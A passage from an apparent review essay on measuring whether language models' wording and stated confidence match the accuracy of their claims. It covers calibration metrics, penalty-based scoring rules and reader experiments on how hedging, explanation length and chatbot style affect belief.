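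Yona and colleagues (2026) report that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, which they take as a sign of weak alignment between wording and confidence. They don't name the models or give results for each one. Hedging everything equally would score 0.71, so even a score at the top of their range could occur with no alignment.

A plot of decisiveness against intrinsic confidence can show whether a model hedges more when it is less confident or hedges uniformly. In 2024, Yona and colleagues made such plots for two of their best-scoring combinations of model, prompt and question set, and found only a weak correlation. Without an instruction to hedge, the five GPT and Gemini models in that study scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Their best score with such an instruction was 0.70, which is also below the score for uniform hedging.

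Applying cMFG to biographies requires a large sample. Each band makes up a tenth of the score, but a model writing about well-documented people may produce only a few claims in the lower bands, and those few would then determine much of the score. Including obscure subjects helps to fill the lower bands, and reporting the number of claims in each band shows which parts of the score are based on too few claims to be reliable.

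### Whether a model uses its markers consistently

A faithfulness score is based on how people interpret a marker such as "probably". A model might use the word consistently, but for a different level of confidence. If its intrinsic confidence in claims marked "probably" were always about 0.9, the word would mislead new readers but still inform those who had learned how the model uses it.

Liu and Cohan tested this with 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They instructed the models to hedge when unsure and to use at most one marker per sentence. For each marker, they calculated the *marker internal confidence*, which is the model's average intrinsic confidence in the sentences that contain it. They then used these averages, calculated separately for each model and task, to predict the model's confidence in new sentences, and measured the average error, weighting each marker equally.

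The error ranged from 0.08 to 0.16 on new questions from the same task, and from 0.12 to 0.29 when Liu and Cohan applied a dictionary from one task to another. The table shows five of the models. The last column gives the variation between markers within a task, which is the standard deviation of their confidence values divided by the mean. A low value means that a model's markers all correspond to similar levels of confidence.

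| Model | Error within a task | Error across tasks | Variation between markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro has the smallest errors of all 13 models, but it is also tied with Gemini 3 Flash for the least variation in confidence between markers. If "probably", "possibly" and no hedge at all go with nearly the same confidence, a dictionary will predict that confidence accurately, but readers will learn almost nothing from the choice of word. GPT-5's dictionary works fairly well within a task, but its error more than doubles when the task changes.

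The models did better at keeping their markers in the same order across tasks. The correlation between rankings was at least 0.68 for 11 of the 13 models. Much of this consistency came from the contrast between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan removed the unmarked sentences, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, but stayed at about 0.78 for Qwen3-1.7B. For most of the models shown, the presence of a hedge is therefore more informative than the choice between "likely" and "possibly".

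The confidence behind a given marker also varied with the difficulty of the task. In eight of the 13 models, it had a correlation of 0.6 or more with the model's accuracy on the task, so "probably" tended to go with higher confidence on easy tasks than on hard ones. If the same holds in biographies, "probably" will indicate more doubt in a biography of an obscure surveyor than in one of a president, and readers will be unable to tell this from the text.

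Liu and Cohan studied answers of a few sentences at most, so these errors may be larger or smaller in longer prose. Anyone making a dictionary for biographies would have to build it from biographies, with separate entries for well-known and obscure subjects, and rebuild it whenever the developer changed the model.

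## Computing calibration and scoring confident errors

After checking each claim and scoring how certain it sounds, an evaluator can compare the two sets of numbers. The usual tools are expected calibration error, the reliability diagram, the Brier score and AUROC. A small invented example shows what each one leaves out.

Suppose five biographies contain 100 claims in total. Of these, 80 are flat statements with a decisiveness of 0.95, and 60 of those are true. The other 20 are hedged, with a decisiveness of 0.60, and 12 of those are true. In all, 72 claims are true and 28 are false.

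### Four measures of the same text

To calculate *expected calibration error* (ECE), the evaluator sorts the claims into groups, or bins, by confidence. For each bin, they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of claims that are right, ignoring its sign. ECE is the average gap, with larger bins counting for more:

> ECE = Σ (bin's share of all claims) × |share right − average confidence|

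The flat claims sound 95% certain and are right 75% of the time, a gap of 0.20. The hedged claims sound 60% certain and are right 60% of the time, so they have no gap. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the claims gives an ECE of 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.16.

A *reliability diagram* plots the same bins, with confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of correct claims on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated text has all its points on the diagonal. Here the hedged claims are on the diagonal and the flat claims are well below it, which means the flat claims are overconfident. The diagram is worth including because ECE gives the size of the gap but not its direction. Each point needs a label with its number of claims, because a point for three claims otherwise looks the same as a point for 300.

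The *Brier score* doesn't need bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence in a claim, p, and the outcome, y, which is 1 if the claim is right and 0 if it is wrong:

> Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

Lower scores are better. A true flat claim adds 0.0025 to the sum, while a false one adds 0.9025. The total is 23.0, so the Brier score is 0.23, and the 20 false flat claims account for more than three-quarters of it. A single Brier score can't show whether a high score comes from bad calibration, poor discrimination or a subject on which nobody could do better.

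AUROC measures discrimination by pairing every true claim with every false one, which here makes 72 × 28 = 2,016 pairs. The true claim has the higher score in 480 pairs, and the 1,296 ties count half. That gives an AUROC of about 0.56, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. Even if all 20 hedges fell on the 28 false claims, the AUROC would be only 0.86.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would still be 0.56 if the flat claims scored 0.61 instead of 0.95.

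### How a useless score can look calibrated

Now suppose the evaluator throws away the decisiveness scores and gives every claim a score of 0.72, the overall share of claims that are true. The table compares this with the original scores and with a version that corrects the flat claims to 0.75.

| Scores | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written: 0.95 and 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.230 | 0.56 |
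| Every claim at 0.72 | 0 | 0.202 | 0.50 |
| Corrected: 0.75 and 0.60 | 0 | 0.198 | 0.56 |

The constant score has a perfect ECE and no discrimination. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) recommends the Brier score as protection against such scores, because only the true probabilities give the best possible expected score. That is correct, but the Brier score gives little protection here, since the constant score beats the text as written and is only 0.004 worse than the corrected version.

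A simple check is to compare a Brier score with the score from giving every claim the same confidence, equal to the share of claims that are right. This baseline is the share right multiplied by the share wrong, which here is 0.72 × 0.28, or 0.202. Confidence scores with a higher Brier score are less accurate, as probabilities, than a confidence of 0.72 for every claim.

Training can lead a model to match its average confidence to its average accuracy without getting better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three reasoning models put nearly all their stated confidence on a few high values, with fewer than 5% of responses below 0.5. They then trained one of them, Qwen3-8B, with a reward that included the Brier score. ECE fell, but AUROC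 did not rise, because the model had only shifted between the same few values until its average confidence roughly matched its accuracy. On a harder set of mathematics problems, its success rate was 39.1% lower than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Researchers disagree about which measure deserves more weight. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, prefer AUROC because ECE and the Brier score can favour a model that always predicts the average. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful in deployment because it doesn't show whether the scores match actual accuracy. The choice depends on the user, since an editor choosing which claims to check needs a good ranking, while someone who reads "probably" and acts on it needs the right level. Poor discrimination is harder to repair than poor calibration, because an evaluator can lower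 inflated scores with a formula, but no such formula can separate claims that share a score. I would therefore worry more about the 0.56 than the 0.16, though a publisher should report both.

### Scoring against sources instead of truth

An evaluator rarely knows which claims are true. Suppose that sources support 44 of the 80 flat claims and 10 of the 20 hedged ones. Scoring the same text against support instead of truth gives a gap of 0.40 for the flat claims and 0.10 for the hedged ones. ECE rises from 0.16 to 0.34, the Brier score rises to 0.38, and AUROC falls to 0.52. If the sources are reliable, the difference comes from 18 claims that are true but have no source, like the one about Thora Vestergren's uncle.

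For a developer who has a reliable answer key and wants to know whether "probably" should mean 0.6 or 0.8, it is better to score a model's confidence against whether its claims are true. A publisher needs evidence for what it prints, so scoring against how well the claims are supported is more useful. But that score depends on which sources the checker can search. A checker limited to Wikipedia will find less support than one with access to archives, which makes the same biography look more overconfident. Two models' scores are therefore comparable only if the checker searched equally hard for both.

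Some evaluators leave out claims they can't confirm or refute from sources, which can change whether a model looks overconfident or underconfident. In the biography audit in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, 88 of 100 claims could be settled from sources. DeepSeek's average stated confidence in those 88 works out to 0.91, and 94% of them were supported, so the model looks slightly underconfident. If the other 12 count as unsupported, the share with support drops to 83%, and DeepSeek looks overconfident unless its average confidence in those 12 was below about 0.21. Reporting both figures shows how much the result depends on the undecided claims.

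### Choices that matter in long text

**Claims in one text are not independent.** *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) tested more than 50 models on tasks with a single correct long output, such as multiplying matrices or predicting what a program returns. When 15% of a model's earlier items were wrong, its later items were right only about half the time.

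Difficult tasks could produce errors throughout an answer even if early errors didn't cause later ones, so the researchers also edited the models' unfinished answers. They used a task that replaces each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner, in which the correct next letter doesn't depend on earlier mistakes. They corrupted right letters or repaired wrong ones, then had the model generate the next letter again. Corrupting letters lowered accuracy more than repairing them raised it, and the share of errors in the whole answer so far mattered more than the share in the last ten letters. This is close to the substitution test that would show whether a wrong date spreads through a biography, although the DNA task is very different from writing a biography.

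Treating 100 claims from five biographies as 100 independent tests therefore exaggerates the precision of the result. If the outcomes within each 20-claim biography have a correlation of 0.2, the 100 claims carry about as much information as 21 independent ones. The margin of error on the 72% grows from about 9 percentage points to about 19.

To allow for this, the evaluator can resample whole texts. They draw biographies at random, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new set is as large as the original. Then they recalculate the score. They repeat this a few thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Five biographies are too few for this to work well. Fifty biographies with 20 claims each would give a much better estimate than five with 200 each.

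**A pooled AUROC can hide a failure to separate true claims from false ones within each text.** Suppose that a model assigns a confidence of 0.9 to all 20 claims about a celebrity, of which 18 are true, and 0.5 to all 20 about an obscure surveyor, of which eight are true. The AUROC for the 40 claims together is 0.77, but within each biography it is 0.5, because the scores are identical. The scores distinguish the two biographies but don't help an editor decide which sentences to check in the surveyor's. Amit and colleagues calculated both pooled and within-text AUROC, and many models scored only between 0.45 and 0.7 within a single output.

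**The choice of bins can change ECE.** If 18 of the 20 hedged claims in the invented set had been true, separate bins for flat and hedged claims would give an ECE of 0.22. A single bin for all 100 would give 0.10, because underconfidence in the hedged claims would partly cancel overconfidence in the flat ones. Very small bins tend to inflate ECE. Twenty perfectly calibrated claims at 0.60 will show a gap of about 0.09 on average by chance.

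Many researchers use ten bins, either of equal width or with equal numbers of claims. Equal-count bins work badly for decisiveness, since 80 claims with the same score would end up in eight bins, and the result would depend on the order of the claims in the file. Using one bin for each distinct wording score avoids this.

**Some claims matter more than others.** Suppose an editor marks ten flat claims as central to the biographies and gives them triple weight. If all ten prove false, ECE rises from 0.16 to 0.29. The editor has to fix the weights before seeing the labels, because weights chosen afterwards can produce almost any result.

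**Leaving claims out can improve the score.** Deleting all 80 flat claims would reduce the invented text's ECE to zero, but it would also reduce the number of true claims from 72 to 12. An evaluation should therefore report the number of true claims alongside calibration, and ideally how many facts from a prepared list the text covers.

### Published results for long text

In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) had five models write about 500 people and 400 subjects in science and geography. Gemini 2.5 Flash split the answers into claims and graded them against Wikipedia. The researchers then tried many methods of scoring confidence. The table shows the highest AUROC among the claim-level methods.

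| Model | Biographies: claims right | Biographies: best AUROC | Science and geography: claims right | Science and geography: best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72% | 0.80 | 71% | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 0.76 | 69% | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65% | 0.78 | 68% | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 0.73 | 74% | 0.70 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69% | 0.79 | 73% | 0.67 |

One of the simplest methods was within 0.01 of the best in every case, and it did better than stated confidence. It generates ten more answers, estimates the probability that each one implies the claim, and averages those probabilities.

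A method could rank claims well and still be poorly calibrated. Most claim-level methods rarely had an ECE below 0.1. PageRank, which scores claims by their position in a network of claims and answers, gave the best ranking for Gemini 2.5 Pro on science and geography, yet its ECE was consistently above 0.6. PageRank scores sum to one across the whole network, so each claim's score is too small to read as a probability.

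When the researchers dropped the less confident half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's biography claims, the share that was right rose from 72% to about 90%. Of every 100 original claims, about 45 right and five wrong ones remained. The filter removed about 23 errors, but it also removed about 27 correct claims, which the 90% figure doesn't show.

These figures measure support in Wikipedia, so they are subject to Wikipedia's limits. Gemini 2.5 Flash also graded its own claims, and Amit and colleagues warn that AUROC can be misleading when the grader's errors share a bias with the confidence scores.

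Liu and Wang report claim-level results for Llama 3.1 8B before and after training it to attach a confidence to each claim. Before training, they estimated confidence from token probabilities. The table gives their results for biographies and adds the Brier score for assigning every claim the same confidence.

| Stage | Claims right | ECE | Brier | Brier of a constant | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
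| Before training | 45.7% | 0.124 | 0.239 | 0.248 | 0.691 |
| After training | 65.9% | 0.189 | 0.268 | 0.225 | 0.676 |

The trained model makes far fewer errors, but its ECE is worse. Liu and Wang explain that the original model was wrong so often that its uniformly low confidence happened to match its low accuracy. The last two columns show that, after training, the confidence scores were less accurate than a constant score would have been, and their ranking was no better than before. AUROC did improve on FactBench, a set of more general requests, from 0.541 to 0.667.

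Calibration can also look better for whole answers than for the claims in them. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) found this in seven models on three sets of questions. A model can correctly estimate that about 70% of a biography is accurate without identifying which claims are accurate. Some studies, including *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025), therefore report both claim-level calibration and the correlation between a passage's average confidence and its accuracy. The correlation helps an editor choose which biographies to check first.

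These studies computed their scores from token probabilities, repeated answers or stated confidence. None scored how certain the prose sounded, so the results show how well a model could warn readers that an answer may be wrong, but not how well its wording does so.

### Making errors cost something

Calibration measures can't be used to determine when a model should withhold an answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that gave only false answers, each with 0% confidence, would have no calibration error, while one that gave only correct answers with 0% confidence would have the maximum error.

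A scoring rule can address this by charging for mistakes. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and an error costs L points. A model with probability p of being right should expect:

> p − L × (1 − p)

This is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). The table shows what happens to a guess with a 60% chance of being right.

| Cost of an error | Confidence needed to answer | Expected score of the guess | Better choice |
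|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | Above 0% | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | Above 50% | 0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | Above 75% | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 9 | Above 90% | −3.0 | Abstain |

No single penalty for errors suits every question, because inventing the weight limit of a lift does more harm than inventing the meaning of an acronym. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose an *open rubric*, which states the scoring rule in the question so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and hold back when the penalty is high.

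They tried this on SimpleQA in February 2026 with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested each model with a safeguard, in which it answered each question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed.

| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | With safeguard | Score at a stated cost of 1 | With safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
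| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard lowered every model's ordinary accuracy, so a developer who cared about that ranking would have a reason to leave it out. When the question stated a penalty of 1 for each error, the safeguard raised every model's score. It also slightly raised accuracy when the question stated that errors carried no penalty, because the models used the second answer to choose the better of the two instead of abstaining.

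With penalties of 3 and 9 for a wrong answer, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, although the instructions set 75% as the threshold for answering. At a penalty of 9, fewer than 90% were right. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they still answered too often.

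This is good evidence that those four models are overconfident about obscure facts, but it isn't a fair comparison of them, because Kalai and colleagues used default settings and did not try to equalize costs. Developers have since released newer models, which need their own test. The researchers also acknowledge that real users seldom state how much an error would harm them.

Instructions can greatly change how often a model declines to answer. GPT-5-mini declined most questions when it had no scoring rule, but only 1.5% when told to make its best guess. Roughly one in eleven of the extra answers was right, which raised its accuracy by about six points to 21.8%, just ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%. Its error rate more than tripled, to 76.7%.

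### What developers and benchmarks report

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a benchmark that penalizes wrong answers by default. Its index runs from −100 to 100, and an error subtracts as many points as a correct answer adds. According to *Beyond Confidence* (2026), the benchmark has 6,000 questions in six areas, including law, health and software engineering, and its prompt tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly. The example prompt doesn't state how much better, so the prompt is only partly an open rubric.

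By the same arithmetic, GPT-5-mini's original SimpleQA results would give an index of about −5 and o4-mini's about −56, which puts GPT-5-mini ahead even though o4-mini was more accurate. But a model that answers every question and gets half of them right scores zero, the same as one that never answers, so the index should always be reported with the percentages of right, wrong and declined answers.

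Developers publish little about calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found calibration results in none of them. They describe the review as illustrative and say it may have missed isolated cases. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 had included such results, so a method for producing them exists. Some developers do score errors. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 as the source of a "net score" that subtracts wrong answers from right ones. This score discourages wild guesses, but it penalizes an error equally whether the model sounded certain or doubtful.

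### From short answers to narratives

In SimpleQA, every model gets the same questions, but a model writing a biography chooses what to mention, so it can avoid errors by sticking to well-known facts. An evaluator can make this harder by using a fixed list of things each biography should cover, such as where the person trained and why they left a job, and marking each item as right, wrong, hedged or missing.

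Hedged claims are harder to score. Kalai and colleagues sort answers into correct, incorrect and declined, and say it would be desirable to extend the method to phrases like "I would guess". Without that extension, penalizing errors can make a text worse. With a penalty of 3 points per error, the 80 flat claims in the invented set earn 60 points and lose 60, while the 20 hedged claims earn 12 and lose 24. Deleting the hedged claims would raise the total from −12 to zero, even though they were the only ones whose wording matched their reliability.

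The Brier score penalizes a hedged error less than a confident one, but it has no natural value for a claim that the text omits. Adapting it to narratives would require deciding how much a reader loses when the text leaves out a claim such as "she probably left over pay", which depends on whether the reader wanted to know why she left or only when.

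## Testing whether fluent wording misleads readers

A calibration score based on wording reflects what readers believe only if they respond to a phrase as the raters did. An answer's length or friendliness, or the knowledge that a machine wrote it, may also sway readers. Researchers therefore have to show people text and ask them what they believe after reading it.

### Designing a reader test

Comparing people's reactions to a fluent chatbot and a clumsy one won't show whether fluency misleads, because the fluent chatbot may also be right more often. The researcher has to vary wording and correctness separately. For the date of Thora Vestergren's depth chart, which came out in 1907, that takes four sentences:

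| | Flat | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| True | She published the chart in 1907. | She probably published the chart in 1907. |
| False | She published the chart in 1904. | She probably published the chart in 1904. |

Each reader should see only one of the four versions of a claim, since anyone who has seen both dates knows that one is wrong. With 40 claims, the researcher can rotate the versions so that every claim appears equally often in each form and every reader gets ten of each. Everything else should stay the same, including the length, the layout and any named source. Readers then estimate how likely each claim is to be true, from 0 to 100%. Another group gives the same estimates without reading any of the versions, which shows how much people already believed the claims.

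Suppose that the average estimates come out like this (the figures are invented):

| | Flat | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 80% | 65% |
| False claims | 75% | 60% |

Flat wording misleads readers in the sense that it raises belief in false claims by 15 points. But it raises belief in true claims just as much, and readers are equally bad at telling true claims from false ones with either wording. Whether flat wording makes readers less accurate overall depends on the share of claims that are false. Assuming every reader gives the average estimate, if half the claims are false, the Brier score is 0.30 for flat wording and 0.24 for hedged wording, where lower is better. If a fifth are false, the scores are 0.14 for flat wording and 0.17 for hedged wording. The scores are equal when about 29% of the claims are false. Researchers should therefore report the share of false claims and give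 separate results for true and false claims.

Detecting a small effect requires many readers. If individual estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points and each person rates one claim, a study needs about 400 people per wording for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference. Asking each person about many claims reduces that number, but like claims from the same biography, estimates from the same person are not independent.

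### Belief, trust and action

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations In Organization-Backed AI Advisors*, distinguish three responses that people can have to a false answer and that researchers often conflate. Skepticism is recognizing that the answer is wrong or may need checking, verification is checking it against another source, and reliance is using it in a decision. One can occur without another. For example, an editor on deadline may doubt a date and print it anyway, while a colleague may believe the date and still look it up.

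A reader test therefore needs to record what people do as well as what they believe. After giving a probability, each reader could choose to print the date, look it up at a small cost, or leave it out.

Many experiments ask people how much they trust a chatbot, which can't by itself show that anyone was misled. A trust rating has no right answer, since eight out of ten may be fair for a system that is usually correct. It also doesn't show which of the system's claims the person accepted. People can also notice an error and forgive it. In *Can you imagine?*, an online experiment by Bernhard, Brendel and Lichtenberg (2025), hallucinations reduced customers' satisfaction with a conversational agent less when the agent seemed more human. This could have happened even if the customers spotted every mistake.

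### What readers can tell from an ordinary answer

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared readers' confidence in a model's answers with the model's own. They showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a model's answer and explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o mini answered short trivia questions. The researchers calculated the models' confidence from token probabilities, which participants never saw.

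In the first experiment, 122 of the participants read explanations in the models' normal style. The table shows how well each set of confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones.

| Model | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Readers were only slightly better than chance at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, although the models' own confidence was a useful guide to which answers were likely to be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the *discrimination gap*. They also found a *calibration gap*, meaning that readers' estimates had a much larger calibration error than the models' confidence. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because readers overestimated the answers' accuracy.

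The choice of questions exaggerates that overestimate. The researchers selected questions to cover the models' range of confidence fairly evenly, so they included many hard ones. GPT-3.5 got 55% of its set right and PaLM 2 got 50%. Someone who expects a chatbot to be right 85% of the time would look badly overconfident here but might be well calibrated on everyday questions. The choice of questions doesn't explain the discrimination gap as easily, because people who expect a high success rate can still judge some answers more likely to be right than others.

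### Hedges and length

The other 179 participants read explanations that the researchers had altered. The researchers prompted the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and produced long, short and minimal versions of each, for a total of nine styles. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The minimal versions gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am not sure the answer is [B]". Each participant saw a question only once, in one style, and the researchers balanced the styles across participants.

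People notice a blunt statement of doubt. With all three models, readers were more confident when the wording was "somewhat sure" than when it was "not sure", and more confident still when it was "sure". The Bayes factor for each step was above 100, meaning the data were over 100 times more probable if there was a difference than if there was none.

Readers were also more confident in answers with long explanations than short ones (Bayes factor of 25), and in answers with short explanations than minimal ones (Bayes factor above 100). The extra text did not help them spot errors. Average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with minimal ones, and the analysis moderately favoured no real difference. This is the best evidence here that a feature of writing can make people more confident without improving their judgment, which is a concern for readers of long research reports.

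Telling a model to express doubt also changed its reasons, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of hedging as cleanly as its design suggests. In one example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts that collide and stick together then have the same velocity. When told to sound unsure, it added that they might be moving in different directions, which is impossible. A reader could have lost confidence because of this error rather than the words "not completely sure". The minimal versions avoid this problem, so anyone repeating the experiment should report the results for those versions separately.

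Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if a model's wording matched its confidence. They used two thresholds to divide answers into low, medium and high confidence, and kept only the ratings in which these came with "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" respectively. In those ratings, readers were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones than readers of ordinary explanations. The calibration gap narrowed for all three models but did not generally close.

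All participants saw hedges that were unrelated to the model's confidence, so they had no chance to learn that a hedge was informative. A system that hedged accurately over months of use might do better than the simulation, or it might do worse if its users stopped noticing the hedges.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence gave participants more accurate beliefs about its answers, but it did not help them answer more of the multiple-choice questions correctly. They chose the model's answer in 82% of cases. When they overrode it, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model's answer to those questions was right 39% of the time. That 39% is well below the model's overall accuracy of about half, so participants had some sense of when the model was wrong, but they usually couldn't pick the right answer themselves. Their doubts might have been more useful if they could have declined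 to answer or looked something up.

### Explanations for and against an answer

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether different kinds of explanation help people catch a wrong answer. They recruited high-school graduates, who could follow an explanation of a physics or mathematics problem from India's entrance exam for elite engineering colleges but were unlikely to solve one themselves. Each participant judged eight DeepSeek R1 answers to these problems, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents per correct judgement. The study had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer. The other four also saw, respectively, the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was right, and arguments both for and against the answer.

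| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, reading the full reasoning trace raised people's acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and barely changed their acceptance of wrong ones, so they separated the two as well as people who saw arguments for both sides. Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade without informing, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right from wrong, but this contrast is sharper than their figures support.

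The researchers also define *false trust* as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and state that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments raised it. By their own table it was highest, at 47.3%, in the group that saw no explanation. It was 43.9% with the argument for the answer, 41.9% with the trace and 40.9% with both sides. (A footnote acknowledges the high baseline and attributes it to participants' limited knowledge.)

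Each percentage in the table comes from about 100 judgements, so it could be off by several points. Acceptance of wrong answers was 3.8 points higher with a one-sided argument than with no explanation, and 7.3 points lower with arguments on both sides. Neither difference is large enough to rule out chance. Showing readers the case against an answer is promising but needs a bigger trial.

The same experiment suggests that satisfaction ratings are a poor guide to how well people judge answers. Participants called the one-sided argument helpful in 83% of cases and the full trace in only 56.5%, yet they judged slightly more answers correctly with the trace. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted only 36% and judged 67% correctly. People tended to be more credulous when they felt an explanation had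 helped, although they may simply have disliked the traces that accompanied wrong answers.

### Conversational and polite chatbots

McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar that tested whether a chatty style makes misinformation more believable. They had 477 people try a chatbot, which they introduced as a new health assistant. Each person chose a question from a list, and the chatbot gave false information in either a highly conversational or a less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People who got the highly conversational version found the information more credible.

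The experiment also varied whether people could check the answer. Some saw a small warning icon, some had to click a verification button before continuing, some could click one if they wished, and some had no such option. The icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of those with a choice clicked. They may have been more doubtful to begin with, so the button may not explain all of the drop in their trust.

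Every participant received false information, so the experiment can't show whether a conversational style makes people worse at telling true from false or just more likely to believe anything the chatbot tells them. For the same reason, it can't show whether the button would also lower belief in true answers. McVerry gives no effect sizes, so the result shows the direction in which the style changes belief but not by how much.

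Another experiment suggests the opposite. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave people a difficult quiz and varied the chatbot's politeness. Politeness made people less susceptible to its errors. The two results can both be right, because a chatbot can be conversational without being polite, and rating a health assistant's credibility is a different task from answering a quiz. Some people may also take a courteous phrase such as "I believe it may be" as a hedge. It would be wrong to claim that a friendly tone misleads people in general until someone varies politeness and hedging separately, with both true and false answers.

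### The confidence that readers infer

When an answer contains no statement of certainty, readers have to guess how sure its author is. Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, studied those guesses in seven preregistered experiments with 506 people in total. In the basic version, participants watched another person or a robot decide which of two squares of visual noise had a faint striped pattern. After each choice, they rated how confident the person or robot seemed. The researchers used the same rules to generate both agents' accuracy and response times, so only the label and the picture differed.

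Participants consistently thought the machine was more confident than the human, even when the researchers called it a computer algorithm instead of a robot or when the task was a general knowledge quiz. The difference was smaller when the task was to categorize emotions, which is more a matter of opinion. In the last experiment, the researchers manipulated what participants believed about each agent's ability, and the results indicated that these beliefs produce the illusion that the machine is more confident.

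None of these agents wrote prose, so the result may not apply to a biography. If it does, an unhedged sentence may sound more certain to someone who knows that a chatbot wrote it. Raters who score decisiveness should then know as much about the author as ordinary readers would.

Readers can think an author is confident without believing the author. As Colombatto and Fleming point out, an adviser may be sure of something that the observer knows to be wrong. In a test, readers should therefore be asked how sure the text seems and, separately, how likely the claim is to be true.

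The speed of a reply may also affect how readers judge it. When people make a choice quickly, it usually indicates confidence. But NYU's *Why Faster AI Isn't Always Better* describes research in which brief delays made a chatbot's answers seem more thoughtful and useful. Anyone comparing two wordings should display them at the same speed.

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) tested whether a chatbot that sometimes declines to answer seems surer of the answers it does give. It compared five versions of a system that differed in whether and how often they refused and whether they explained their refusals. How confident the system seemed in its definite answers did not differ reliably between versions, whether those answers were genuine or hallucinated. Readers apparently did not conclude that a system that refuses some questions has higher standards for its other answers. This limits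 the harm when such a system hallucinates, but it also means that readers won't give it credit for its caution.

### Wrong advice and readers' own confidence

A reader who accepts a false claim may also become surer of their own knowledge. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people on how wrong advice affects whether people answer at all. Participants got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. Some could ask an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, and the researchers had chosen the questions so that the model would get them wrong. From the second experiment on, they showed participants the model's recorded wrong answers instead of querying it live.

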